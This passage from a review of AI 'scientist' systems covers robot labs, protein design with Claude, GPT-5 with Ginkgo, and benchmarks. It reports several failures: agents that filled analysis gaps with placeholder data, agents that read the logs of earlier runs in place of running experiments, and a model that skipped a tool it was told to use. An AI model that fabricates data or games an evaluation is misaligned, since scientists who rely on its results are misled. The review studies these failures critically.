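People prepared the stock solutions and reference samples, reviewed each plan for safety, occasionally moved plates between machines and carried files between computers with no network connection. Brunnsåker and colleagues write that the system needs no intellectual input from people beyond defining its scope and limits. That is a fair description of a single run, but in defining the scope, people also decided what form a hypothesis could take.

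The study evaluated nine hypotheses. The table gives the predictions as the robots tested them, so some reverse the original wording.

| | Prediction | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arginine makes caffeine more harmful | It did, and by more than the control | Held |
| 2 | Glutamate makes spermine more harmful | It did, but glutamate inside the cells did not rise | Partly held |
| 3 | Glutamate makes formic acid more harmful | It made the acid less harmful, and the control did so far more | Failed |
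| 4 | Glutamine protects against acetic acid | It made the acid more harmful, and so did the control | Failed |
| 5 | Lysine makes very high sugar levels more harmful | It protected the cells | Failed |
| 6 | Arginine protects against lithium | Little effect | Failed |
| 7 | Proline protects against lactic acid | Little effect | Failed |
| 8 | Aminoadipate protects against formic acid | It protected them partly | Held |
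| 9 | Proline makes formic acid more harmful | Existing data showed no such effect | Failed |

Hypothesis 8 is the best example of a closed loop. After hypothesis 3 failed, the system looked for chemicals inside the cells that predicted growth under formic acid, and aminoadipate was the highest-ranked one available. The follow-up experiment found that growth improved by 7% for each millimole per litre of aminoadipate. Brunnsåker and colleagues say nobody had shown this before. But aminoadipate and formic acid are each highly toxic to yeast, so part of the apparent protection may be because cells that are already barely growing can't slow down much further. Hypothesis 9 required no new experiment, because the database already held suitable data from a control.

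The system was not good at predicting results. In five of the first seven experiments, the chosen amino acid had a clear effect under stress, but only two of the five effects went in the predicted direction. Guessing the direction at random would do about as well, although five cases are too few to be sure. All seven negative controls also had statistically significant effects, even though the system had chosen amino acids that its model linked to no effect. Amino acids are nutrients, so they may commonly interact with stress in yeast. Running the same robots on randomly chosen pairs of amino acids and stresses would show how common these interactions are.

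The laboratory work is more convincing. Every condition had at least ten biological replicates (separately grown cultures), and about a third of the 976 measurements of cell chemistry were for quality control. The study therefore shows that software and robots can test a simple hypothesis in a well-controlled experiment with little human labour, but not that they choose good hypotheses.

### Protein binders from a contract laboratory

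In August 2026, Anthropic reported a much larger campaign that used outside firms. The task was to design binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target protein. Many drugs work this way. *Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) describes how two Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, chose where on each target to bind, installed open-source design software, generated and scored candidates, and returned 30 ranked designs per target. Each session lasted 24 or 48 hours.

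People chose the targets, paid for computing, approved access requests, restarted crashed sessions and ordered the proteins. They did not work on the designs, but much of the human expertise had gone in beforehand, through a prompt of about 16,000 words. About a third of the prompt was scientific guidance, and the rest covered operational matters such as pacing the budget, delegating work and verifying results. The team revised the operational parts over test campaigns until Claude could reliably keep working for two days.

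Adaptyv and Twist Bioscience separately made and tested the proteins without knowing which model had designed each one or how highly Claude had ranked it. They found binders for 14 of 15 targets, and 354 of 1,320 designs (27%) bound. Anthropic had ordered 1,440 designs, but the other 120 were for a sixteenth target, which clumped together during testing and gave no usable data. Counting those as failures lowers the rate to 25%. Of the designs that Claude ranked first for a target, 49% bound, so its ranking helped predict which designs would bind.

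Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) gives the usual success rate as 10–15%, a figure from a public database. Comparing Claude's results with that rate is only a rough guide because targets vary enormously in difficulty. Claude's own results ranged from no binders in 90 attempts for one bacterial protein to 90% for the easiest target. Mythos Preview did better with one target per session (35.1%) than with 14 at once (26.7%), but the single-target sessions had nearly three times the computing budget per target and covered a slightly different set of targets, so it's unclear how much the narrower focus helped.

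The best comparison with people involves RBX1, a protein that helps cells to destroy other proteins. In an open competition, 9 of 245 new designs had bound to it, compared with 28 of Claude's 90. Claude's tightest binder had a dissociation constant of 3.9 nanomolar, and the winning entry had one of 45 when the laboratory remade it and tested both on the same plate. The dissociation constant $K_D$ is the concentration at which half of the binding sites are occupied, so a lower value means tighter binding. In the simplest model, the occupied fraction at concentration $L$ is

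$$\frac{L}{L+K_D}$$

At 10 nanomolar this gives 72% for Claude's binder and 18% for the competition winner. This is impressive, but Claude's reading material included reports on Adaptyv's earlier competitions and collections of published binders. People who entered a competition could not use its results to design their entries.

Nobody tested whether the binders do anything useful, and a protein can attach firmly to a target without blocking or activating it. Nobody determined the structure of a bound pair either, so where each binder attaches is still a prediction. Adaptyv describes binding as only the first step towards a drug. A candidate must also be stable and possible to manufacture, have the intended effect in living cells, and prove safe and effective in animals and patients.

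Adaptyv also calls this an open-loop experiment, because Claude never received the results and so could not design a better second batch. The campaign is strong evidence that an agent can do the computational part of protein design at an expert level. It covers less of the research loop than the Chalmers study, which used its results to choose another experiment.

### GPT-5 and Ginkgo's robots

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks did close the loop for an optimisation problem. They aimed to lower the cost per gram of one fluorescent test protein made by cell-free protein synthesis, which uses a mixture of DNA, various chemicals and lysate (the working contents of broken-up cells). GPT-5 proposed mixtures, Ginkgo's robots in Boston made and measured them, and GPT-5 used the results to propose more.

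This went on for six rounds over six months. OpenAI's announcement gives a total of 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates. Smith and colleagues give the same approximate totals for the whole project but attribute 29,527 mixtures and 480 plates to the six rounds. The cost fell 40%, from the best published figure of $698 per gram to $422, while the yield per litre rose 27%.

It is hard to tell how much of this improvement came from GPT-5. The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of mixture divided by the grams of protein it produces:

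$$\frac{\$1{,}676}{2.4\text{ g}}\approx\$698\text{ per gram},\qquad \frac{\$1{,}283}{3.04\text{ g}}\approx\$422\text{ per gram}$$

The cost of a litre fell by about $393. Judging by the paper's figures, roughly five-sixths of this came from using less lysate and DNA, the expensive ingredients. GPT-5 did not find that saving, because Ginkgo's procedure used the same amounts of both in every reaction. It did find mixtures that produced more protein despite having less of both, but with help from Ginkgo's staff, who improved the lysate and the DNA after the third round. They also gave GPT-5 internet access, analysis software, more detailed data and the paper that described the previous record, and performance jumped in the next round.

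The $698 also comes from another group's publication. A fairer test would run the earlier recipe alongside the new ones with the same lysate and DNA, and would give a conventional optimisation program the same number of plates. Without such a test, the 40% is best credited to GPT-5, Ginkgo's staff and the robots together.

The study is more informative about reliability. GPT-5 wrote about twice as many plate designs as the team needed, because some failed the automatic checks. Of the 480 that ran, two had fundamental flaws. In one, GPT-5 converted units incorrectly, so every well on the plate received only two sugars and produced no protein. Another language model scored many of the designs in advance, but the best mixtures came from both high- and low-scoring designs. This is one more reason to doubt that models can judge which experiments will succeed.

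Besides loading the machines, people wrote all the instructions that controlled the robots, so GPT-5 could vary the recipe but not the procedure. They also retested the best mixtures by hand in small tubes, where yields are higher than on plates, and the $422 figure comes from those tubes. When the team used one of the best recipes on twelve other proteins, only six reached a level visible in a standard test. OpenAI acknowledges that it has not yet shown that the gains extend to other proteins.

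### Dexterity, tacit skill and breakdowns

All these robots move liquids between plates of a standard shape, which suits yeast cultures and protein mixtures but suits much of biology less well. In the 2024 interview with Freethink, Rodriques said that each of FutureHouse's robots could do only one thing. He hoped that within five years robots would be able to use ordinary laboratory equipment, for instance by putting a plate into a centrifuge. But he said they were very far from having the dexterity to pick up a mouse, anaesthetise it and inject a substance into its tail vein. For some time, an AI Scientist that needs evidence from animals will probably depend on people to carry out the experiments.

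Tacit skill, the practical knowledge that people use without writing it down, is harder to measure. King lists it among the areas where human scientists remain superior. In a small example from the Ginkgo study, GPT-5 noticed from the data that replicates disagreed too much, but it was Ginkgo's staff who tested the stock solutions by hand and changed those that were forming solids or dispensing poorly. A model that receives only numbers can detect a problem long before it can identify the cause. Cameras and better sensors would presumably help.

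Autonomous laboratories still need people to fix breakdowns, even at night. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots make and test new materials. When a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, the work halts, and the robots can't always restart it. A graduate student then gets an alert in bed, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem remotely. Robots in a busy laboratory make thousands of movements, so even a 99.9% success rate leaves several failures. The A-Lab works mostly with powders, many of which can probably wait until morning, but a similar stoppage in biology may ruin the experiment because living cells keep growing or start to die.

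An automated lab can run smoothly and still reach wrong conclusions. In 2023 the A-Lab's team reported in *Nature* that it had made dozens of new materials in a matter of days. Outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and the journal later corrected the paper.

### A 97% success rate in simulation

Agents already seem quite good at writing protocols for robots. In *From Prompts to Protocols*, Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026) connected Claude models to software that runs automated laboratories. A scientist describes an experiment in ordinary language, and the agent assembles a protocol from a catalogue of available devices and tasks. The first attempt was correct in 63 of 65 trials (97%).

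All 65 trials mixed colours in a simulated laboratory and used only four different requests. For those requests, the data are compatible with a true success rate of about 89% to 99%, but they are much weaker evidence about other experiments. The trials used no physical robot, so spills, jams and drying out could not occur.

In one of the two failures, the agent's code lacked a line it needed to run, a mistake that software can easily detect. In the other, the protocol mixed the colours without first fetching a beaker. The automatic checks did not stop this, though it would have made a mess on a real bench.

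The agent also made questionable assumptions when the request was vague. When asked to optimise how a drug is purified by forming crystals, it at first aimed only for a high yield and ignored purity. It corrected such problems when the researchers let it ask questions. In another test it assumed a balance did not need zeroing, which could make every later measurement wrong while the protocol appeared to run perfectly.

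The 97% figure therefore supports the claim that an agent can turn a clear request into a valid sequence of known steps, which could save scientists a lot of tedious programming. The figure doesn't measure how often a real laboratory would complete the protocol, or how often the resulting data would answer the question. Xu and colleagues recommend counting completed actions, valid experiments and confirmed claims separately, because a laboratory can improve at one without improving at the others.

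## Analysing results and deciding what to test next

In the analysis step that follows an experiment, an AI Scientist works out what the raw data show. In the revision step, it decides how much to change its confidence in the hypothesis, what to test next and when to stop. Both steps take place on a computer, so dexterity is no longer the obstacle.

Suppose a laboratory gives a drug to three mice, leaves three others untreated and measures the activity of 20,000 genes in 1,000 cells from each mouse. The agent has to match every file to the right mouse, remove dead cells and failed measurements, and then choose a statistical test. Cells from one mouse resemble each other, so a test that treats all 6,000 cells as independent will find differences in almost every gene, even though the experiment compares only three mice with three others. Testing each gene at the usual 5% threshold would also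 flag about 1,000 genes even if the drug did nothing, so the agent needs to correct for the number of tests. It then has to interpret the remaining differences. A gene may look more active because the drug switched it on, because the drug killed the cells in which it was less active, or because someone processed the cells from the treated mice on a different day.

Agents can usually write the code for these steps, but the judgement is harder. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro*, which presents a benchmark for such judgements, gives examples such as telling biological signal from noise and recognising when the data cannot answer the question. Agents can also worsen the old problem of selective reporting, because they can quickly try dozens of reasonable-looking analyses and report the most striking one. Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*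 that a significant result on one dataset does not verify a claim, since nobody may have run the analyses that would have contradicted it. They want agents to spend most of their effort looking for ways a claim could fail.

### Finding the right data

Many analyses start from public databases, and mistakes in retrieving the data are hard to spot later. Laura Luebbert, a researcher at the Broad Institute, gives an example in a post on Anthropic's website. Her team asked Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, to search NCBI Virus, a US government portal, for Ebola sequences from human patients in Africa during the first half of 2014, with limits on length and quality. A manual search found 266 sequences, but Claude returned 106, 15 and 5 when given the same request three times.

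The team then used the sequences to estimate when the outbreak began. The manual set gave January 2014, in line with earlier reports. One of the agent's sets gave 1922, an obvious error. Another gave April 2014, which looks plausible but is wrong because that set lacked the sequences from Guinea.

Luebbert mostly blames the infrastructure. Many of the portal's filters are available only in its web interface, where a virologist can click through them. A program has to combine several services, download results in batches and do the remaining filtering itself. Agents often stopped partway through large downloads or applied a filter incorrectly. The records are also inconsistent. For three influenza sequences from Korea, the location field is empty and the region field contains only "Asia", so the country appears only in the name of the virus.

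Her team's remedy was gget virus, a deterministic retrieval tool, which means that the same request to the same database always returns the same records. It works out which filters the underlying services can apply, applies the others itself, retries failed downloads and keeps a log. Nasri, Gurev and colleagues (2026), in *Deterministic access to global viral sequence data enables robust agentic scientific discovery*, tested six systems on 120 requests, three times each:

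| System | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.9% | 92.8% |
| Biomni, a biomedical agent | 22.5% | 90.0% |
| Edison Analysis | 40.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 67.1% | 98.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.2% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.3% | 99.7% |

Most of the remaining errors came from how agents used the tool. Some agents filtered correct results a second time and made them wrong, and in 25 runs GPT-5.2-pro did not use the tool despite being instructed to.

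The same people built the tool and the benchmark, so the benchmark suits the tool. It also checks only the number of sequences, so a wrong set of the right size would pass. Still, the improvement is far too large for these flaws to explain. Newer models need the help less, and Luebbert expects that its benefit could soon approach zero. But at a success rate of 91.3%, a project with five such retrievals would get all of them right only 63% of the time if errors were independent, compared with 98.5% at the higher rate. There is also little reason to pay for a model to work out a database query from scratch whenever someone needs one.

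### From raw files to a study's results

Once an agent has the data, it has to complete many analysis steps that depend on each other. Stanford HAI reports that frontier models scored roughly 17% on BixBench, a 2025 set of fairly short bioinformatics analyses. That score is older and doesn't describe today's leading models.

Its successor, *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026), is much larger. It gave agents the raw data from 20 published studies, along with a research objective and instructions about methods. The agents had to reproduce 138 of the studies' intermediate and final results, such as tables of genes whose activity had changed. The average task came with 67 GB of data, and the average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43.

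A program compares each result with the published version. For a table of gene activity, it multiplies a score for recovering the right genes, a score for recovering the right samples and a measure of how closely the numbers agree. Scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.90 give

$$0.95\times0.95\times0.90\approx0.81$$

which passes, because the threshold is 0.80. If the agreement were 0.88 instead, the product would be 0.79 and the table would fail. An agent's score on a task is the share of its results that pass.

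In August 2026 the best of 13 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 0.48. By mid-October five newer models had moved slightly ahead of it on the public leaderboard, Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026):

| Model | Average score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.523 | $59 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with a fallback model | 0.515 | $65 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.502 | $42 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.492 | $44 |
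| Grok 4.6 | 0.488 | $65 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.480 | $34 |

With 20 tasks, these differences are probably too small to rank the models. The rise from 17% to 52% doesn't measure progress either, because the two benchmarks contain different tasks. Koch and colleagues say that each step of a BixBench3 task is about as hard as a whole BixBench task. Agents can now complete many such steps in sequence, which is better evidence of progress.

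The pass threshold may make agents look worse than they are. Experts rated 25 results, and those whose main meaning they judged intact scored 0.80 on average. The team used that average as the threshold, so some results that experts considered acceptable presumably fall below it. On the other hand, the instructions name the tools, settings and comparisons to use, so a score of 1.0 would show that an agent can carry out a plan after a scientist has chosen the question and the method.

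Large datasets caused the clearest difficulty. The 13 models averaged 0.36 on tasks with less than 100 GB of data and 0.10 on larger ones. The effect of longer chains of analysis was less consistent. Agents passed 30% of results that came directly from raw data, 44% of those one step further on and 24% of those beyond that. In low-scoring runs, agents often didn't finish the analysis because they stopped early or kept retrying something that didn't work. Some filled gaps with placeholder data, which is the most worrying of these failures because made-up data may be harder to notice than a crash.

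### Answers that don't recur

BixBench3 treats the published analysis as correct, although the original scientists may have made mistakes or had other reasonable options. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (April 2026) describes a benchmark that avoids this problem. Experts wrote 99 questions whose answers they knew independently of any analysis, such as which gene a laboratory had disabled in a set of cells, or which two samples came from the parents of a third sample's donor. Agents can use any method.

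Up to five experts attempted each of the 99 questions, and 76 were solved by at least one expert. Claude Opus 4.6 was right in 77.4% of its attempts on those 76 and 23.5% of its attempts on the 23 that no expert solved. Mythos Preview, a stronger model, reached 30% on those 23.

Each model attempted every question five times, which shows how consistently it answered correctly. Of the solvable questions that Opus 4.6 got right at least once, it got 86% right at least four times. For the difficult questions, this fell to 44%, and it got another 44% right only once or twice, apparently by luck. These percentages are imprecise because they seem to come from only nine difficult questions, with four in each group. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a similar drop in consistency, from 75% to 22%.

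An agent that finds the correct answer in one of five runs earns some credit on a benchmark, because the benchmark has an answer key. A scientist asking a new question has no key and can't tell that answer from the four wrong ones. Running an agent several times is therefore useful mainly as a warning. Nobody should rely on any of the answers if they disagree, and even answers that agree may share a mistake.

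Scores have risen since April. In Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), updated on 5 November, Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads with 81.1%, followed by GPT-6.1 Sol with 79.6%. Opus 4.6's April results work out to about 65% over all 99 questions, but the comparison is loose because Vals AI ran the models with different software and, judging by its error counts, used only 90 of the questions. When models were wrong, they mostly answered confidently instead of expressing doubt.

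### Does the answer come from the data?

An agent can also be right without learning anything from the experiment. In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li (2026) edited the data behind 18 benchmark questions about gene activity in single cells. In one version they removed the evidence for the correct answer, and in another they reversed it so that a different answer became correct. They then ran the same agents on every version.

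Agents based on Claude answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data, and still answered 83% correctly with no data at all. In just 41% of cases, an agent gave the correct answer, reacted when the evidence disappeared and followed the evidence when it was reversed. In one run, Zhang and Li had deleted the gene that identifies a certain type of cell. The agent's output included a statement that the gene was missing, but the agent still gave that gene as its answer, as "the only option left".

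These were multiple-choice questions about well-known biology, which makes recall and elimination unusually effective. A good scientist would also use background knowledge, but relying on it is a problem when the data contradict it, because discoveries often consist of such contradictions. On ten questions, hiding the gene names raised the share of runs that followed the reversed evidence from 58% to 93%. A laboratory could easily take the same precaution whenever the analysis doesn't depend on knowing the names. The study also found that, of 22 benchmark questions that the data could settle, four had official answers that the data did not support.

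### How much should one result change a belief?

The standard answer comes from Bayes' theorem. Take a hypothesis with a prior probability of 0.2, meaning that one in five hypotheses of this kind turns out to be true. The experiment detects a true effect 80% of the time and gives a false positive 10% of the time. After one positive result,

$$P(H\mid+)=\frac{0.2\times0.8}{0.2\times0.8+0.8\times0.1}=\frac{0.16}{0.24}\approx0.67$$

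Of 100 such hypotheses, 20 would be true, and the experiment would detect 16 of them. It would also give positive results for 8 of the 80 false ones, so 16 of the 24 positives would be real.

A lab can then repeat the experiment on those 24 hypotheses with fresh cells and reagents, so that any errors are independent of the earlier ones. About 12.8 of the 16 true hypotheses pass again, but only 0.8 of the 8 false ones do, so the probability that a hypothesis passing both times is true rises to $12.8/13.6\approx0.94$.

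A repeat with the same reagents is much less informative. If a contaminated batch caused many of the false positives, perhaps 60% of the false hypotheses would test positive again instead of 10%. That would leave 4.8 false hypotheses alongside the 12.8 true ones.

| Evidence | True hypotheses left | False hypotheses left | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One positive | 16 | 8 | 0.67 |
| Then a positive with a new batch | 12.8 | 0.8 | 0.94 |
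| Then a positive with the same batch | 12.8 | 4.8 | 0.73 |
| Then a negative with a new batch | 3.2 | 7.2 | 0.31 |

An agent that treats the same-batch repeat as independent will calculate 0.94 when the correct figure is 0.73. More replicates on the same plate won't fix this. The most useful follow-up experiment changes whatever could have produced a false positive, such as the reagent batch, the assay type or the person doing the work.

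Selective reporting causes a similar problem. If an agent tries five independent analyses and reports any positive one, the false-positive rate rises from 10% to about 41%. At least one analysis will almost always detect a true effect, but a reported positive now brings the probability that the effect is real to only 0.38. Different analyses of one dataset are not fully independent, so the actual increase in false positives would be smaller, but the agent should still report how many it tried.

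When to stop repeating a test depends on how much a mistake would cost. Suppose the next stage costs $90,000 and produces nothing if the hypothesis is false. After one positive result, the expected waste is $30,000, so an independent repeat for $2,000 is clearly worth running. After two, the expected waste is about $5,300, so a third test isn't worth running if it costs more than that.

### Whether agents change their minds

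Agents often fail to revise their beliefs this way. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) studied more than 25,000 agent runs across eight areas, mostly in chemistry and materials science. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the three models studied, labelled each step in the agents' records as a hypothesis, a test, a piece of evidence, a revision and so on. In 68% of the records, the agent obtained a result but didn't use it. The agent revised a belief after contrary evidence in 26% of records, and tested one hypothesis in several independent ways in 7%.

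The 68% is the share of records in which agents ignored a result at least once, not the share of results they ignored. A model may also change course without writing down why. The models tested were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, all from 2025 or earlier, so current rates may be considerably better. The 7% figure is perhaps the most relevant to the batch problem, because independent tests protect against a shared error.

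One remedy is to record a probability for each hypothesis and let the agent change it only by attaching evidence that passes a check, as in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026). The agent can declare a hypothesis supported at 0.8 or above and refuted at 0.2 or below. Under these rules, the hypothesis in the example above would remain open after one positive result and after a repeat from the same batch, but after two independent positive results the agent could declare it supported.

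Takahara and Mizoguchi tested this protocol on questions about which crystal structures are most stable in a computer model of atomic forces. An ordinary planning agent using GPT-5.5 spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and never recorded a change of belief. With the protocol, the same model regularly recorded such changes. In one case, it gave a textbook explanation a probability of 0.50, lowered this to 0.14 after testing and rejected the explanation.

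The protocol makes a mistaken update easier to find, but it can't ensure that the update is right, because the model still chooses the probabilities. Every hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7 ended up supported, either because the model judged well or because it didn't test those hypotheses hard enough. The comparison with the planning agent covered how the agents worked and didn't measure how often they reached the right conclusion.

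### Albert in five invented worlds

To study the whole cycle of testing and revision without help from memory, researchers can invent the laws of nature. Rowstron and Chadha (2026), in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?*, did this at ARIA, a British public agency that funds ambitious research. They built a simple AI Scientist called Albert and placed it in five virtual worlds, modelled on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal inference. Each world had about five hidden rules, unlike those on Earth, and between three and six simulated instruments. Albert consists of five agents:

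- The Explorer makes some initial observations.
- The Theorist reads the results so far and proposes several hypotheses, some riskier than others, with an experiment for each.
- The Director chooses which hypothesis to test, or decides that the theory is complete and submits it.
- The Technician runs the chosen experiment without altering the plan.
- The Chronicler condenses old records when they become too long for the model to read.

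After the Explorer's turn, the others repeat their work until the Director submits a theory or 24 hours have passed. Rowstron and Chadha ran each model three times in each world and counted only its best run. Scores rose sharply over about six months of model releases, but unevenly across the worlds:

| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Causal inference | All but one rule | All rules |
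| Chemistry | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ecology | At most 3 of 5 | At most 3 of 5 |
| Genetics | At most 3 of 5 | At most 3 of 5 |
| Physics | At most 3 of 5 | At most 3 of 5 |

No model found all the rules in the ecology, genetics or physics worlds, but the successes in the other two are good evidence that language models can do more than repeat or recombine rules they have seen. Readers must take this partly on trust, because ARIA keeps the rules secret to stop them entering training data. Rowstron and Chadha themselves worry that if models help create such worlds, the puzzles may accidentally suit models.

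The scoring was generous in two ways. It counted the best of three runs, which hides unreliability, since a model that solves a world in 30% of its runs has a 66% chance of solving it at least once in three. It also didn't penalise wrong rules, so a theory with three correct rules and two invented ones scored the same as a theory with only the three correct ones. In a real laboratory, someone would have to waste time testing the invented rules. The scoring was strict in giving no credit for partly correct rules. Language models from the two families under test did the grading, but they agreed with each other and people checked many of the results. Several worlds had little random noise, so they barely tested the statistical caution that real data require.

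In early runs, some agents found the logs of previous attempts and tried to read them instead of doing the experiments. Rowstron and Chadha don't regard this as cheating, since old logs are useful evidence and nobody had forbidden reading them, but they isolated the runs from each other. Laboratories that use a second agent to check the first should likewise keep the first agent's notes from it. If the second agent has read those notes, it may repeat the first one's mistakes, so its agreement is weaker evidence that the result is right.

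Newer models are much better at finding hidden rules, at least in games. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games in which an agent has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Every leading model scored below 1% when the benchmark launched, and GPT-6 Astra has since scored 62.7%, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). It used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Testing it in ARIA's physics world would be interesting.

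### Forty parameters and a budget

In ARIA's other task, Albert had to optimise an alloy of 40 ingredients by setting the amount of each between 0 and 1. Every experiment returned noisy estimates of four properties, including hardness and conductivity. The first 15 experiments carried no penalty, but each later one lowered the final score, so Albert had to decide when further searching was unlikely to improve the alloy enough to make up for the penalty. The score depended on the alloy's true quality, so stopping at a lucky measurement led to a lower score than the measurement suggested.

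Rowstron and Chadha compared four versions of Albert over 50 runs per model. One used the instruments directly. Another could also write and run code, a third could keep general advice from earlier runs (but not specific recipes), and a fourth had both code and memory. ARIA's *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026) reports "almost no automatic benefit" from adding code and memory.

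This seems to be because the models used the same tools very differently. With code, Gemini 3.1 found the best alloys on average, but it needed about 159 experiments per run, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4. The Gemini models tended to write ambitious search programs that exceeded the time or memory limits. GPT-5.4 more often kept its best alloy so far and tried small variations on it. When GPT-5.4 had memory as well as code, it needed about 22 experiments. In one of its better runs, it abandoned a script that had timed out, wrote a smaller one and submitted its answer after 21 experiments.

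Memory within a single run may matter more than advice carried over from earlier ones. Buntz reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. This doesn't contradict ARIA's result, because games and alloys are such different problems. The sensible course for someone building an AI Scientist is to keep a full working record within each project, and to add code or long-term memory only after comparing the same model with and without the addition.

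## Running the whole loop: Robin and Kosmos

ARIA's Albert worked in invented worlds, where simulated instruments return results almost at once. FutureHouse's Robin ran a similar cycle with living cells, and people did the laboratory work. Edison's Kosmos can pursue a question through a dataset for much longer than Robin could, but it does no laboratory work.

### How Robin chose a target

People chose the disease, dry age-related macular degeneration (dry AMD), which gradually damages the central part of the retina. It threatens the sight of about 1.5 million people in the United States and has few treatments.

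In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave the system only the disease's name. It reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, each with a cell experiment for testing drugs. A language model then compared the proposals in pairs. The top-ranked proposal concerned the retinal pigment epithelium (RPE), a layer of cells that swallows and digests the worn-out tips of the eye's light-sensing cells. This swallowing, called phagocytosis, weakens with age, and more so in people with AMD. Robin proposed looking for drugs that strengthen it.

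The link to the disease is plausible, though weak phagocytosis could be a result of the damage rather than a cause. Convenience also influenced the choice, because FutureHouse's prompts specified assays that were simple and gave quick results as well as being biologically relevant. A slow assay could therefore have been passed over even if it modelled the disease better.

| Step | Who did it | Outcome |
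|---|---|---|
| Choose the disease | People | Dry AMD |
| Choose a mechanism and an assay | Robin | Strengthen phagocytosis in RPE cells |
| Propose and rank drugs | Robin | 30 existing drugs, after a review of about 400 papers |
| Choose drugs to test | People, from Robin's ranking | The top five |
| Adapt and run the assay | People | Raw measurements from treated and untreated cells |
| Analyse the data | Robin, with a prompt from people | A compound called Y-27632 worked |
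| Choose a follow-up experiment | Robin | Measure gene activity in treated cells |
| Run it and match the readings to genes | People | Gene counts for each sample |
| Compare gene activity | Robin | ABCA1 was three times as active |
| Propose more drugs | Robin | A second list, which included ripasudil |
| Test ten of them | People | Raw measurements |
| Analyse the data | Robin, with a prompt from people | Ripasudil worked best |
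| Stop and write the paper | People | A preprint in May 2025 |

Rodriques and colleagues call the intellectual framework "entirely AI-driven". That is mostly fair for the hypotheses, but people also made scientific decisions when they adapted the assay and wrote the prompts for data analysis. In Robin's original version, a language model chose which tool to use next, but it nearly always chose the same sequence, so FutureHouse replaced it with an ordinary script.

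To rank the 30 drugs, another model judged 300 of the 435 possible pairs. Ghareeb and colleagues then gave each drug a strength $w$ that best fitted all the verdicts, using the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{w_i}{w_i+w_j}$$

A drug of strength 3 should beat a drug of strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. Like Co-Scientist's Elo ratings, these strengths summarise the judge's preferences and contain no evidence from cells.

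FutureHouse based the judge's instructions on experts' choices. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten, more than double what random selection would give. But experts who saw the same pair again chose the same drug only 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, so their preferences are a rather unsteady standard. The judge repeated its choice 88% of the time, which makes it more consistent than the experts but not necessarily more accurate.

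### The first drugs and ABCA1

The five candidates were exendin-4, fingolimod, the protein MFGE8, Y-27632, and a combination of two compounds, AICAR and TUDCA. Robin had suggested testing them on cells from patients or on ARPE-19, a standard line of human RPE cells, and the researchers used ARPE-19. Robin had also suggested feeding the cells labelled fragments of light-sensing cells, which is what RPE cells swallow in the eye. The researchers instead used beads made from *E. coli* bacteria because they had them on hand. The beads glow only in acid, so they light up after a cell has swallowed them and moved them into its digestive compartment.

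The cells spent an hour with a drug, or with the solvent DMSO alone as a control, and then three hours with the beads. An instrument measured the glow of individual cells, taking at least 4,000 readings per well. Finch, Robin's data-analysis agent, excluded debris, clumps and dead cells before comparing each drug with DMSO. Scientists differ in where they draw the line for these exclusions, and Finch's choices also vary between runs, so Robin can run ten separate analyses and combine them.

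Y-27632 nearly doubled phagocytosis, according to *Put the Lab in the Loop*, which summarises the later *Nature* version of the study. The compound blocks Rho kinase (ROCK), an enzyme that helps control a cell's internal skeleton. The effect makes sense because a cell has to reshape itself to swallow something.

Robin then recommended sequencing RNA from treated cells to see which genes became more or less active. Finch compared six samples, some with Y-27632 and some without, and found a threefold rise in the activity of ABCA1. This gene makes a pump that moves cholesterol and other fats out of cells. Researchers had already linked a related gene, ABCA4, to macular degeneration, and cells that digest more fatty material might well need to pump more fat out.

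The adjusted p-value was about $2\times10^{-83}$, so chance variation between the samples is not a serious explanation. But we can't tell from the p-value whether ABCA1 helps cause the increase in phagocytosis, results from it, or responds to the drug in some unrelated way. Ghareeb and colleagues acknowledge that any treatment that increases phagocytosis might produce the same changes. A good next test would be to block ABCA1 and check whether Y-27632 still increases phagocytosis.

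### Ripasudil and a fourfold disagreement

Ripasudil, the best performer in the second round, also blocks ROCK. Japan has approved it for glaucoma, a disease that damages the optic nerve. In the 2025 preprint, Finch's analysis showed that ripasudil increased phagocytosis 7.5-fold over DMSO, while a human analysis of the same data showed a 1.75-fold increase. *Put the Lab in the Loop* reports a much smaller gap in the *Nature* version, with 1.89-fold for Robin and 1.75-fold for the human analysis.

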